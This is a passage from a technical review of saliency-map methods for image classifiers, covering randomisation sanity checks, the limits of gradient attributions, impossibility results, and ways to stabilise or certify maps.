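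For integrated gradients and gradient times input, the result depends on whether the comparison uses absolute or signed scores. A bird's outline stayed visible after several randomization steps, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. The correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have the values (0, 0, 1, 1), and two unrelated networks have the gradients (0.5, −0.3, 0.8, −0.6) and (−0.7, 0.4, −0.5, 0.9). The products are (0, 0, 0.8, −0.6) and (0, 0, −0.5, 0.9). If the signs are ignored, both maps highlight the last two pixels, although the third pixel supports the class in the first map and the fourth supports it in the second.

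Adebayo and colleagues reported that Grad-CAM passed the test, but this result also depends on the similarity measure. By SSIM, Grad-CAM's maps for Inception v3 stayed about as close to their originals as guided backpropagation's maps did to theirs.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Their accuracy on new images was at chance. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit, so a viewer could easily mistake its map for a sensible explanation.

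### Why guided backpropagation resembles an edge detector

An edge detector marks sharp changes in an image's brightness. It uses no classifier or training data, yet Adebayo and colleagues show that its output looks strikingly like a guided backpropagation map of the same photograph.

They explain the resemblance with a network that has one small filter, a ReLU at each position and a sum over all positions. In a simpler version, the input is a row of dark pixels (0) followed by bright ones (1), and the filter adds −1 times each pixel to 0.6 times its right-hand neighbour. The filter gives 0 inside the dark area, 0.6 at the border and −0.4 inside the bright area, so the ReLU is active only at the border. The gradient is −1 at the last dark pixel, 0.6 at the first bright one and 0 everywhere else. The map therefore marks the edge even though the filter is untrained. Other weights can give nonzero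 gradients inside the bright area, but these gradients are the same at every pixel there, so the map still changes only at the border.

This account also applies to the plain gradient, so it can't explain why only guided backpropagation fails in deep networks. A likely reason is that guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every ReLU. In the plain gradient, positive and negative signals from many paths partly cancel, and what remains depends on the exact weights. Guided backpropagation has fewer negative signals to cancel the positive ones, so its map depends mostly on which units are active. Adebayo and colleagues cite a supporting theoretical analysis by Nie and colleagues, who found that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image when the weights are random.

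### Does the outcome depend on the task?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the standard tasks unfairly. In an image of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only object. A trained network's map should highlight it, and a random network's map may too, so similar maps don't show that the method ignores the model.

They therefore designed tasks in which part of the image is irrelevant. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photograph, the espresso in this example, came from one of five classes, and only that class determined the label. After training, a ResNet18 labelled about 77% of the pairs correctly. Its guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while a random network's map highlighted both photographs. Similarly, when they placed digits next to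 simple shapes, the map highlighted whichever the network had learned to recognise.

These examples show that guided backpropagation maps can depend on what a network has learned, whereas an edge detector's output can't. They don't show that the maps depend on the class, and in Li and colleagues' tests the maps hardly did. Both findings can be true if training stops the lower layers from responding to the baboon, while choosing another class changes only the signal that enters at the top.

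### How noise and layer order affect the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, criticise the way the test measures similarity. For two patches with the same average score, SSIM reduces to

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Unrelated patches have a covariance of zero, so random noise gets a value close to 0, which counts as an excellent result.

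Noise also helps a method in the randomisation test when its maps contain some real information. Suppose a map consists of a fixed pattern plus noise of equal variance, and randomising the network changes only the noise. The covariance between the original and new maps is then half of each map's variance, so SSIM is about 0.5. A method that produced the same pattern without noise would have an SSIM of 1 and look much worse, although randomisation left the informative part unchanged in both. Gradients of deep networks behave much like noise, so the test favours them.

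The order of randomisation matters because the lower layers keep their learned weights until the end. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both before and after the upper layers are randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised everything above layer 12 in a VGG-16 network, the outlines of a fish and a face still received scores, and the lake and the grass still did not.

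Strong activations also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. Binder and colleagues consider two equal-sized groups of units that feed into a unit with random weights. If every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, their theorem implies that the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. In residual networks, shortcuts also carry signals past the randomised layer. Randomising one layer near the top of a ResNet-34 left its 1,000 logits clearly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should have stayed similar.

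These arguments are convincing for partly randomised networks. They are weaker for the final step, when the lower layers are random too. Guided backpropagation maps still hardly changed at that step.

Binder and colleagues also report that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP beat the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on a faithfulness test. They replaced the 30 highest-scored regions of each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured the fall in the class score. But blurring changes sharp edges a lot and flat areas hardly at all, so an edge detector might also do well on this test. Including one as a control would have shown how much of the advantage came from edges.

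Some researchers conclude that the randomisation test should only pass or fail methods, because it can't rank those that pass. This limit is sensible because the amount a map changes reflects both its dependence on the model and noise.

### The revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) propose two replacements for the model parameter randomisation test (MPRT). One of them, Smooth MPRT, starts randomising from the bottom layer and averages each map over about 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing maps. With less noise, the gradient maps from the randomised model looked more similar to the originals, so the gradient methods did worse on the test. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. The noise that averaging can remove therefore explains only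 a small part of the gap.

Efficient MPRT compares only the original network with a fully random one, and doesn't measure similarity at all. It sorts the scores in each map into bins and computes the entropy, which is highest when the scores are spread evenly over the bins:

efficient MPRT = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

For example, if four bins hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the scores, the entropy is 0.94. If randomisation spreads the scores evenly, the entropy rises to 1.39, a relative increase of 0.47. A larger increase is better, because a map of a network that has learned nothing should be less orderly.

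This avoids rewarding noise that was there from the start, but ignores position. If a highlighted patch moved from a dog to the grass without changing shape, the entropy would stay the same and the method would score zero, even though the map now highlighted a different part of the image.

The new test ranked guided backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing one of the original conclusions. No method was consistently best, and random maps sometimes ranked slightly above LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad. Every method's maps changed somewhat when the weights changed, so Hedström and colleagues conclude that all the methods pass the yes-or-no version of the test.

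Each test also received a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably it reacted to harmless and disruptive changes. One of the revised tests scored highest in all 16 settings, but the best score was only 0.74 and many of the differences were small.

The randomisation test remains in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists it with both layer orders, along with a variant that inserts random activations at one layer without changing the weights. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomises layers from the top, from the bottom and one at a time, and finds low correlations once the first layer is random. Its maps come from 1,000 masks, so sampling error could account for part of the change. Repeating the explanation with the weights unchanged would show how much.

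### Adding the same function to every logit

A gradient map can depend entirely on the network's weights and still misdescribe how the network classifies. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this with the softmax formula:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

If fᵢ is the logit of class i, adding the same function g(x) to every logit multiplies the softmax numerator and denominator by exp(g(x)), which cancels. The probabilities therefore stay the same for every input. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇fᵢ to ∇fᵢ + ∇g, and g can be any function.

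Take two classes with the logits (2x₁, 0). The probability of the first class is exp(2x₁)/(exp(2x₁) + 1), so the prediction depends only on x₁. Adding 5x₂ to both logits gives (2x₁ + 5x₂, 5x₂):

| | Original network | After adding 5x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the first logit | (2, 0) | (2, 5) |
| Gradient of the second logit | (0, 0) | (0, 5) |
| Gradient of the first logit minus the second | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
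| Probability of the first class at x₁ = 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The new map ranks x₂ first, although x₂ has no effect on the classification. The map is also perfectly stable, because the gradient is (2, 5) at every input and computing it involves no randomness.

Integrated gradients and occlusion have the same problem. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients of the first logit also gives (2, 5), and under occlusion, removing x₂ lowers that logit by 5. Each method describes the logit correctly, but the class depends on more than one logit.

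The usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly prevent such a shift. The derivation proves that logit maps can be misleading, but it doesn't show how large the shared part of the logits is in ordinary networks.

### The generative model inside a classifier

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is surprising that they often highlight the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the logits also describe what typical images of each class look like. They define a joint probability density for images and classes:

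p(x, class i) = exp(fᵢ(x)) / Z

The constant Z makes the total probability 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the ordinary softmax probabilities, so this reading is consistent with the classifier. If all the classes are equally common, the gradient of fᵢ is also the gradient of log p(x | class i). This gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of the class under this implicit generative model.

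In the example, adding 5x₂ makes inputs with a high x₂ more common in both classes by the same factor. The implicit model of the data changes, but x₂ still doesn't help tell the classes apart. A logit map can therefore highlight features that are typical of a class but aren't evidence for that class over another.

Srinivas and Fleuret tested this idea with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. They used a training penalty called score matching to bring the implicit model closer to the real data, and the reverse penalty to push the model away from them. They then generated images by repeatedly changing random inputs to raise a logit. A separate classifier recognised 59% of the images from the ordinary network, 73% after score matching and 16% after the reverse penalty.

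Score matching also improved the gradient maps. When the researchers removed the lowest-scored pixels, accuracy stayed higher than with the ordinary network's map. The score-matched network's maps were even better than the ordinary network's own maps at predicting which pixels the ordinary network did not need. A map is meant to explain one particular model, but this result suggests that it may score well on the test by highlighting pixels that are informative in general.

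Score matching also changes how sharply the network's function bends, which weakens the evidence for the generative account. A penalty that only kept gradients small improved both the generated images (80% recognised) and the maps. Smoother functions could therefore explain the better maps without a role for the implicit model.

### What probabilities fix

Explaining a probability removes the shift problem completely. Its gradient is

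∇pᵢ = pᵢ(∇fᵢ − Σⱼ pⱼ∇fⱼ)

Adding ∇g to every logit gradient adds the same amount to the first term and the average, so it cancels. In the example, the gradient of the first class's probability is 2p₁(1 − p₁) with respect to x₁ and 0 with respect to x₂, both before and after the shift. Srinivas and Fleuret likewise recommend that deletion tests track probabilities or accuracy instead of logits.

But probabilities saturate. At x₁ = 0 the gradient is (0.5, 0), while at x₁ = 5 the probability is close to 1 and the gradient is only (0.00009, 0). Srinivas and Fleuret warn that noise from training can easily dominate such small values. Probabilities also don't prevent the rapid ripples described earlier, and they depend on other classes' scores, which is why Simonyan and colleagues chose logits instead.

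The difference between two logits avoids both the shift and the saturation caused by softmax. In the example, its gradient is (2, 0) everywhere. With more than two classes, the user has to choose which other class to compare with, so the map explains why the network scored one class higher than that particular alternative.

### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines what a user can infer from a feature's score about how the model would respond to a change near the input. Its theorem covers methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, which here can be a set of inputs. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of functions that each take one feature, a feature's score depends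 only on that feature's function.

The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. It also assumes that the possible models include every combination of the local behaviour in question with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size are flexible enough to satisfy the last assumption.

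Suppose a user wants to tell from the score whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. Under these assumptions, the guaranteed chance of being right for models whose output would rise and the guaranteed chance for models whose output would fall add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin.

One feature is enough to see why. With the input at 1 and the baseline at 0, completeness fixes the score at f(1) − f(0), whatever the function does in between:

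| Function | Score | Effect of raising the feature slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| Reaches 1 at x = 0.5, then stays flat | 1 | None |
| Reaches 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls to 1 and keeps falling | 1 | Output falls |

The proof generalises this construction. For any local behaviour and any score, Bilodeau and colleagues build a model that has both by adjusting the function between the neighbourhood and the baseline. A score of zero therefore doesn't show that a feature has no effect. They cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

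This problem arises with a single model, unlike the theorem by Caraker and colleagues about collinear features, which compares several models.

The theorem is a worst-case result, and trained networks might avoid the difficult cases. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this with a simple family of functions, axⁿ − x with a random a. For certain baselines, the score has the wrong sign for between 25% and 50% of the functions.

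*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) calls the theorem unsurprising because simple scores can't capture a highly complex model. This criticism seems too strong, since the functions in the table are simple, with at most two straight pieces. The theorem in *Sum-of-Parts* itself concerns even simpler functions with one group of correlated features, and the paper proposes scoring groups of features together to avoid the problem.

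Several things remain possible. If the model is linear, the scores describe it exactly. The plain gradient always identifies whether the output responds to a sufficiently small change. And a user can answer the question directly by running the model on many altered inputs. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, the chance that n random trials detect an effect of at least ε within a distance δ is

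1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five trials give a 92% chance of detecting the effect of one feature. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that testing ten features together takes about 20,000 trials for a chance above 90%.

### When methods disagree

Two methods can each be stable and still give different maps of the same model. Krishna and colleagues found in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) that data scientists often resolve such conflicts with ad hoc rules.

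Sarpong and Commey trace disagreement to five choices that define a method:

- how it calculates the output when features are missing
- what reference it compares the input with
- what path it follows between the two
- how it draws altered inputs
- what total its scores must preserve

If studies reported such assumptions using a proposed ten-item checklist, it would be easier to separate real conflicts from apparent ones, such as those between maps with different baselines. If all five choices are the same and the maps still differ, the cause is more likely sampling error or a mistake in the code.

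Neither better reporting nor performance tests clearly show which method a user should prefer. Li and colleagues found no method that was best on all their measures, though Grad-CAM and RISE did fairly well on most. The tests can also conflict, as the randomisation and occlusion results for guided backpropagation show.

### Do maps help people find spurious cues?

People often use saliency maps to check whether a classifier relies on a spurious cue, such as a watermark on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models to rely on cues they had added to the images, so they knew what a good explanation should reveal. The explanations were ineffective when the user didn't know the cue in advance, especially if the cue was hard to see, like a blurred background.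 Saliency maps also suggested that normal models relied on cues they didn't use.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested a narrower version of the task: how well a feature's score predicts whether changing that feature would affect the output more than usual. For each of eight datasets, they trained ten networks and explained 20 examples. On the three image datasets, integrated gradients, SHAP, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all did about as well as guessing. On tabular data, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better.

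The image result is weak evidence about watermarks because it concerns single pixels. A watermark covers many pixels, and a map could highlight the right area while ranking the pixels inside it badly.

Studies that test for a particular cue report more encouraging results. Li and colleagues used saliency maps to diagnose spurious correlations in a dataset. OSCAR (2025) needs a model trained on the suspected shortcut, and GRAIL (2026) could reveal a heart classifier's reliance on age only because its developers had chosen to score age. These methods can confirm a suspected cue, which is easier than discovering one that nobody has thought of.

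### When a rough map is enough

Defenders of saliency maps can accept most of these criticisms, because many uses don't require accurate scores for individual features. For example, an engineer can use a map to choose which regions to mask first. If the map is wrong, the engineer will find out by masking those regions, which takes only a few runs of the classifier.

A map can also be useful for finding something in an image. Adebayo and colleagues mention a system that uses guided backpropagation to detect shadows in ultrasound scans. Its users can compare the output with the shadows themselves, so it may not matter how well the map describes the classifier. Even a map that ignores the learned weights may show what the network's architecture tends to pick out, which Adebayo and colleagues consider acceptable if that is all the task needs.

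Nguyen and colleagues describe a study of collapsed lungs in which maps based on a transformer's attention matched the abnormal regions better than Grad-CAM maps did, and doctors rated them more highly. In another study, of eye disease, the maps differed considerably from specialists' markings. A map that matches doctors' markings can help them find an abnormality, but the match doesn't show that the classifier used that abnormality.

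A rough map is not enough to show that a classifier ignores a watermark, or which change would reverse a loan applicant's rejection. Both require changing the input and testing how the output responds.

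## Methods that make saliency maps more stable, and what they cost

Researchers make saliency maps more stable by averaging several maps, by training the classifier so that its gradient changes more slowly, or by keeping only the parts of a map that they can prove won't change. These methods require more computation or reduce accuracy, and they also change what the map describes.

### Averaging over noisy copies

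The formula for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient maps of n noisy copies of an image, is

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(x + zᵢ), with each zᵢ drawn from N(0, σ²)

Every pixel value gets its own noise, with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues express σ as a percentage of the range from the darkest to the brightest value. They chose 10–20% by eye and found that the best level depends on the image.

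The average of many gradients is the gradient of an average. With enough copies, SmoothGrad therefore gives the exact gradient of a different function, the mean class score over all noisy versions of the image. It describes a neighbourhood, whereas the plain gradient describes a single point. For min(1, x₁ + x₂), each SmoothGrad score is the share of noisy copies in which the features sum to less than 1:

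| Input | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.49) | (1, 1) | (0.53, 0.53) |
| (0.5, 0.51) | (0, 0) | (0.47, 0.47) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

Smoothing removes the jump at the crease but not the saturation at (1, 1), because noise this weak almost never moves the input onto the sloping part of the function. Smoothing also doesn't always stabilize the feature ranking. For max(x₁, x₂), moving the input from (0.51, 0.50) to (0.50, 0.51) changes the smoothed scores only slightly, from (0.53, 0.47) to (0.47, 0.53), but the top feature switches from x₁ to x₂.

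SmoothGrad also averages over a fairly large neighbourhood, since noise of 10–20% makes an image visibly grainy. In the CIFAR-10 example from Kiourti and colleagues, much weaker noise made a network misclassify half the copies, so SmoothGrad may include gradients from images that the classifier gets wrong.

Smoothing also makes the maps of separately trained networks more similar. Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared the networks' maps before and after averaging over 100 copies of each image with 15% noise, and did the same for pretrained networks with different architectures. The Jaccard index in the table measures the overlap between the maps' 500 highest-scored pixels.

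| Method | Networks | SSIM, plain | SSIM, smoothed | Jaccard, plain | Jaccard, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Two ResNet50s | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Integrated gradients | Two ResNet50s | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Grad-CAM | Two ResNet50s | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
| Gradient | ResNet50 and Swin-T | 0.095 | 0.140 | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Integrated gradients | Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.053 | 0.121 |

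The Jaccard index rose in every row but stayed low. For the gradient maps of the two ResNet50s, an index of 0.122 means the networks shared about 22% of their top pixels, up from about 11% without smoothing. Smoothing therefore leaves most of the variation from retraining.

### Averaging over models

A more direct way to reduce the variation between training runs is to train several networks and average their maps for the same image. Woerl and colleagues proposed this after measuring how much maps depend on the random start of training. Averaging preserves what the maps share, while the variance of the rest falls in inverse proportion to the number of networks.

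For ResNet18, Ye and Farnia report a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59 for the plain gradient, so two networks' maps had a similarity of about 0.26. If the networks' deviations are independent, averaging the maps from ten networks multiplies the squared ratio by ten, and two such averages would have a similarity of about 0.78. With 30 networks in each average, the similarity would be about 0.91. Ye and Farnia give the need to train all of those networks as the method's main drawback.

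The averaged map describes the group of networks as a whole. If three networks have learned x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2, as in the earlier example, their averaged gradient is (0.5, 0.5). This is correct for a classifier that averages the three outputs, but wrong for the first network, which ignores x₂. Averaging therefore suits a researcher studying the data better than an engineer checking one deployed network.

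### Training a smoother classifier

Training can make the plain gradient more stable, so each map needs only one backward pass. Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the maps cleaner, and that combining this with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps.

*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, a study from March 2026, explains the effect with a bound for a single-layer model f(x) = H(w · x), where w holds the weights and H is a smooth curve. The gradient is H′(w · x) times w. For two nearby inputs x and x′,

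‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|H″| × ‖w‖² × ‖x′ − x‖

where H″ is the curvature of H. The weights count twice because they determine both how far the sum w · x moves and how large the gradient is. Take the softplus curve with sharpness 10, whose largest curvature is 2.5. With weights of length 2 and a step of 0.1, the gradient can change by at most 1. Halving the weights cuts this to 0.25, and so does dividing the sharpness by four.

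The bound only motivates the method, because it doesn't cover ReLUs and such a simple model can't explain changes in the ranking of pixels.

The study combines adversarial training with a smoothing block added after the network's first block. In adversarial training, an attack searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then learns from the altered image. The smoothing block blurs each feature map with a Gaussian filter, combines the blurred maps using learned weights and adds the result to the original feature maps.

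The researchers trained networks on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. They tested the maps on 1,000 images per dataset that all three versions of the network classified correctly. The table gives results for the plain gradient:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Sparsity | Relative output stability | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
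| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary | 89.9% | 9.5% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | Adversarial | 79.9% | 67.7% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | With smoothing | 80.3% | 66.8% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 90.9% | 4.8% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | Adversarial | 80.5% | 54.3% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | With smoothing | 80.8% | 53.9% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
| Imagenette | Ordinary | 96.3% | 1.6% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
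| | Adversarial | 70.8% | 12.2% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | With smoothing | 66.6% | 13.5% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

The Gini index measures sparsity. It is 0 when all pixels score equally and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total score. Lower relative output stability is better. ROAD tests faithfulness by removing the highest-scored pixels and measuring the loss of accuracy, so a higher faithfulness score is better.

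As described earlier, adversarial training raised SSIM but worsened relative output stability. It also made the maps sparser. Adding the smoothing block raised SSIM further and reversed most of the damage to relative output stability on Fashion-MNIST and Imagenette, but almost none on CIFAR-10. For the plain gradient, the block never restored relative output stability to its level under ordinary training, though mean or median filters sometimes did.

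Small differences in this measure are weak evidence. The paper reports two values for integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian smoothing, 4.36 in one table and 4.16 in another, and the ordinary network's value of 4.25 lies between them.

The loss of accuracy is much clearer. On Imagenette, which has only ten easily distinguished classes, the final network made about nine times as many errors as the ordinary one. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional networks on the full ImageNet, and found that the adversarially trained ones were 11 to 21 percentage points less accurate. Their gradient-based maps located objects better, but Grad-CAM and the masking methods showed no significant improvement. Someone who already uses Grad-CAM or masking methods therefore has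 little reason to accept the loss of accuracy.

Training a network to resist attacks on its predictions doesn't necessarily protect its saliency maps from attack. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, attacked the maps of two small networks for handwritten digits. The top quarter of pixels before and after the attack overlapped by 58.5% for the adversarially trained network and 57.3% for the ordinary one. The overlap was above 80% for a network trained specifically to resist attacks on its maps.

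*Robust Ranking Explanations* (Chen et al., 2023) also targets the maps directly. Its method, R2ET, trains networks to keep their most important features securely ranked above the rest, and the networks retained their accuracy. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues) presents R2ET as an alternative to adversarial training, which needs much more computation. The large loss of accuracy may therefore come from adversarial training rather than from making maps stable in general.

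People tend to trust a classification more when they see a robust network's saliency map. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated maps for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 images from 1 to 5. Their average rating for trust in the classification was 2.02 with the ordinary network's maps and 3.14 with maps from adversarial training with smoothing. Yet the ordinary networks were about ten percentage points more accurate on both datasets, so the clearer maps raised trust in the less accurate classifier.

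Robust networks may produce clearer maps for a geometric reason. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, consider a linear classifier with two classes and no bias. The smallest change that alters its decision has length

‖x‖ × |cos δ|

where δ is the angle between the image x and the gradient. For an image of fixed size, the classifier can be more robust only if the gradient points more nearly along the image, so that the map looks more like the picture. They trained ResNet50 networks with increasingly strong penalties on the gradient, and the resemblance grew with robustness on ImageNet. On handwritten digits it levelled off. A map that resembles the photograph is easy to read, but this resemblance alone is weak evidence that it identifies the right features.

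### Certifying individual pixels

Averaging and training make maps steadier on average, but a deliberate attack may still find a change that disturbs them. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can do so. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify pixels one by one, using any saliency method:

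1. Make 100 copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and compute a saliency map for each.
2. In every map, mark the highest-scored K% of pixels as 1 and the others as 0.
3. For each pixel, count how many maps mark it as 1.
4. Certify the pixel as important if a statistical test shows that its probability of being marked 1 is above a threshold τ. Certify it as unimportant if the same holds for 0. Otherwise, leave it undecided.

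The guarantee holds for any change to the image whose length is below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, Φ⁻¹(τ) is 0.674 and R is about 0.10.

The formula follows from how much the noise distributions around the original and altered images overlap. Changing the image by a distance d shifts all its noisy copies by the same amount, which can lower a probability of τ to Φ(Φ⁻¹(τ) − d/σ) at worst. This bound reaches one half when d equals R, so the pixel's more common label stays the same for any smaller change. Repeating the procedure on the altered image could still leave the pixel undecided, because the probability may have fallen below τ.

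The test in step 4 leaves a pixel undecided even if 80 of the 100 maps mark it as 1, because a pixel whose true probability is only 0.75 would reach that count about 15% of the time. With τ at 0.95, no method had any certified pixels, because even a count of 100 wouldn't be enough. A pixel with a true probability of 0.95 has a 0.6% chance of reaching 100, and the test allows an error of only 0.1%.

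A radius of 0.10 is very small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 256 levels, it covers a one-level change in about 650 of a photograph's 150,528 values. Changing every value by 8 levels, as Ghorbani and colleagues did, moves the image about 120 times that distance. Adding more noise gives a larger radius, but the maps then vary more and fewer pixels pass.

Anani and colleagues tested 12 methods on ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the transformer ViT-B/16, using 100 ImageNet photographs. They did not run LRP or CAM, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, on the transformer. They computed maps both at the pixels and at the network's final spatial layer, and measured three things:

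- **Robustness:** the share of pixels that are certified as either important or unimportant.
- **Localisation:** in a grid of four photographs from different classes, the share of certified important pixels that fall in the right photograph.
- **Faithfulness:** how fast the classifier's confidence falls as the certified important pixels are removed.

RISE and LRP offered the best balance of robustness and localisation. At the pixel level, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels and LRP the second largest, while gradient times input and integrated gradients had almost none. Removing the pixels that RISE and LRP marked most important also caused the steepest falls in confidence. On the transformer, RISE kept this balance, but the methods related to Grad-CAM did poorly.

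A high share of certified pixels can mislead. At the final layer, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation had the most certified pixels on the convolutional networks, but their maps were almost constant grids that located the right photograph no better than chance. Removing the marked pixels still lowered the classifier's confidence sharply, probably because the grid pattern disrupted the network.

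The other problem is that a method that produces pure noise can get a perfect score when K is small. Each pixel would be outside the top 5%, for example, in 95% of the maps. That is well above the threshold of 0.75, so with enough copies every pixel would be certified as unimportant. This does not happen at K = 30% or 50%, which Anani and colleagues used for their main comparisons. For smaller values, the share of pixels certified as important is more informative.

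RISE also takes much more computation than LRP. Each RISE map uses 6,000 masks, so certifying one photograph takes 600,000 runs of the classifier. LRP needs about one forward and one backward pass per noisy copy, so it is far more practical when the network's internals are available.

### Certificates for a whole map

Earlier certificates give one number for the entire image. Levine and colleagues guarantee a minimum top-k overlap. If all smoothed scores lie between 0 and 1 and the change to the image has length at most ρ, then at least i of the top K pixels stay in the top K whenever

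Φ(Φ⁻¹(hᵢ) − 2ρ/σ) ≥ h₂ₖ₋ᵢ

Here hᵢ is the i-th largest smoothed score. Guaranteeing 80 of the top 100 pixels (K = 100, i = 80) requires comparing the 80th score with the 120th. If ρ = 0.03, σ = 0.15 and the 80th score is 0.60, the 120th must be at most 0.44.

This calculation assumes an unlimited number of noisy copies. With the 50 copies SmoothGrad usually uses, sampling error widens the required gap to at least 0.79, which is too large to be useful when scores range from 0 to 1. With 8,192 copies, sampling error adds only about 0.06 to the required gap, but ordinary SmoothGrad maps still gave almost no guarantee, probably because a few extreme pixels push all the other scores close to zero, leaving no gaps between them.

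Levine and colleagues solved this by setting the top pixels of each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0 before averaging. A pixel's smoothed score is then the share of noisy maps in which it is a top pixel. The pixel-level method compares this same share with τ.

Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, smooth maps without thresholding, using noise drawn evenly from a ball around the image. They guarantee a minimum cosine similarity between the smoothed maps of the original and altered images. For an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the guaranteed similarity was only 0.17 to 0.30, depending on the radius of the ball and the size of the change. Even 0.30 corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, so two maps can meet this guarantee and look very different.

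| Certificate | What it guarantees | Noisy copies per image |
|---|---|---|
| Anani and colleagues | The more common label of each certified pixel | 100 |
| Levine and colleagues | A minimum number of shared top pixels | 8,192 |
| Wang and Kong | A minimum cosine similarity | 100,000 by default |

Wang and Kong report a computation time of about 15 seconds per ImageNet photograph. Processing 100,000 copies in that time would require computing more than 6,000 maps a second, so the ImageNet runs probably used fewer copies.

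The pixel-level certificate is the most useful of the three for someone reading a heatmap, because it shows which parts of the map are reliable. A single score for the whole map can be low because of a few unstable pixels in an unimportant region.

All three certificates cover only the smoothed map, and two of them cover only its thresholded form, which discards the differences between scores within the top K%. The original map can still change completely. The guarantees also hold only for fixed weights, so a retrained network may have a different map with an equally good certificate. They don't ensure that the predicted class stays the same, and they aren't evidence of faithfulness, since a constant map would pass at any radius.

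### Does stability cost faithfulness?

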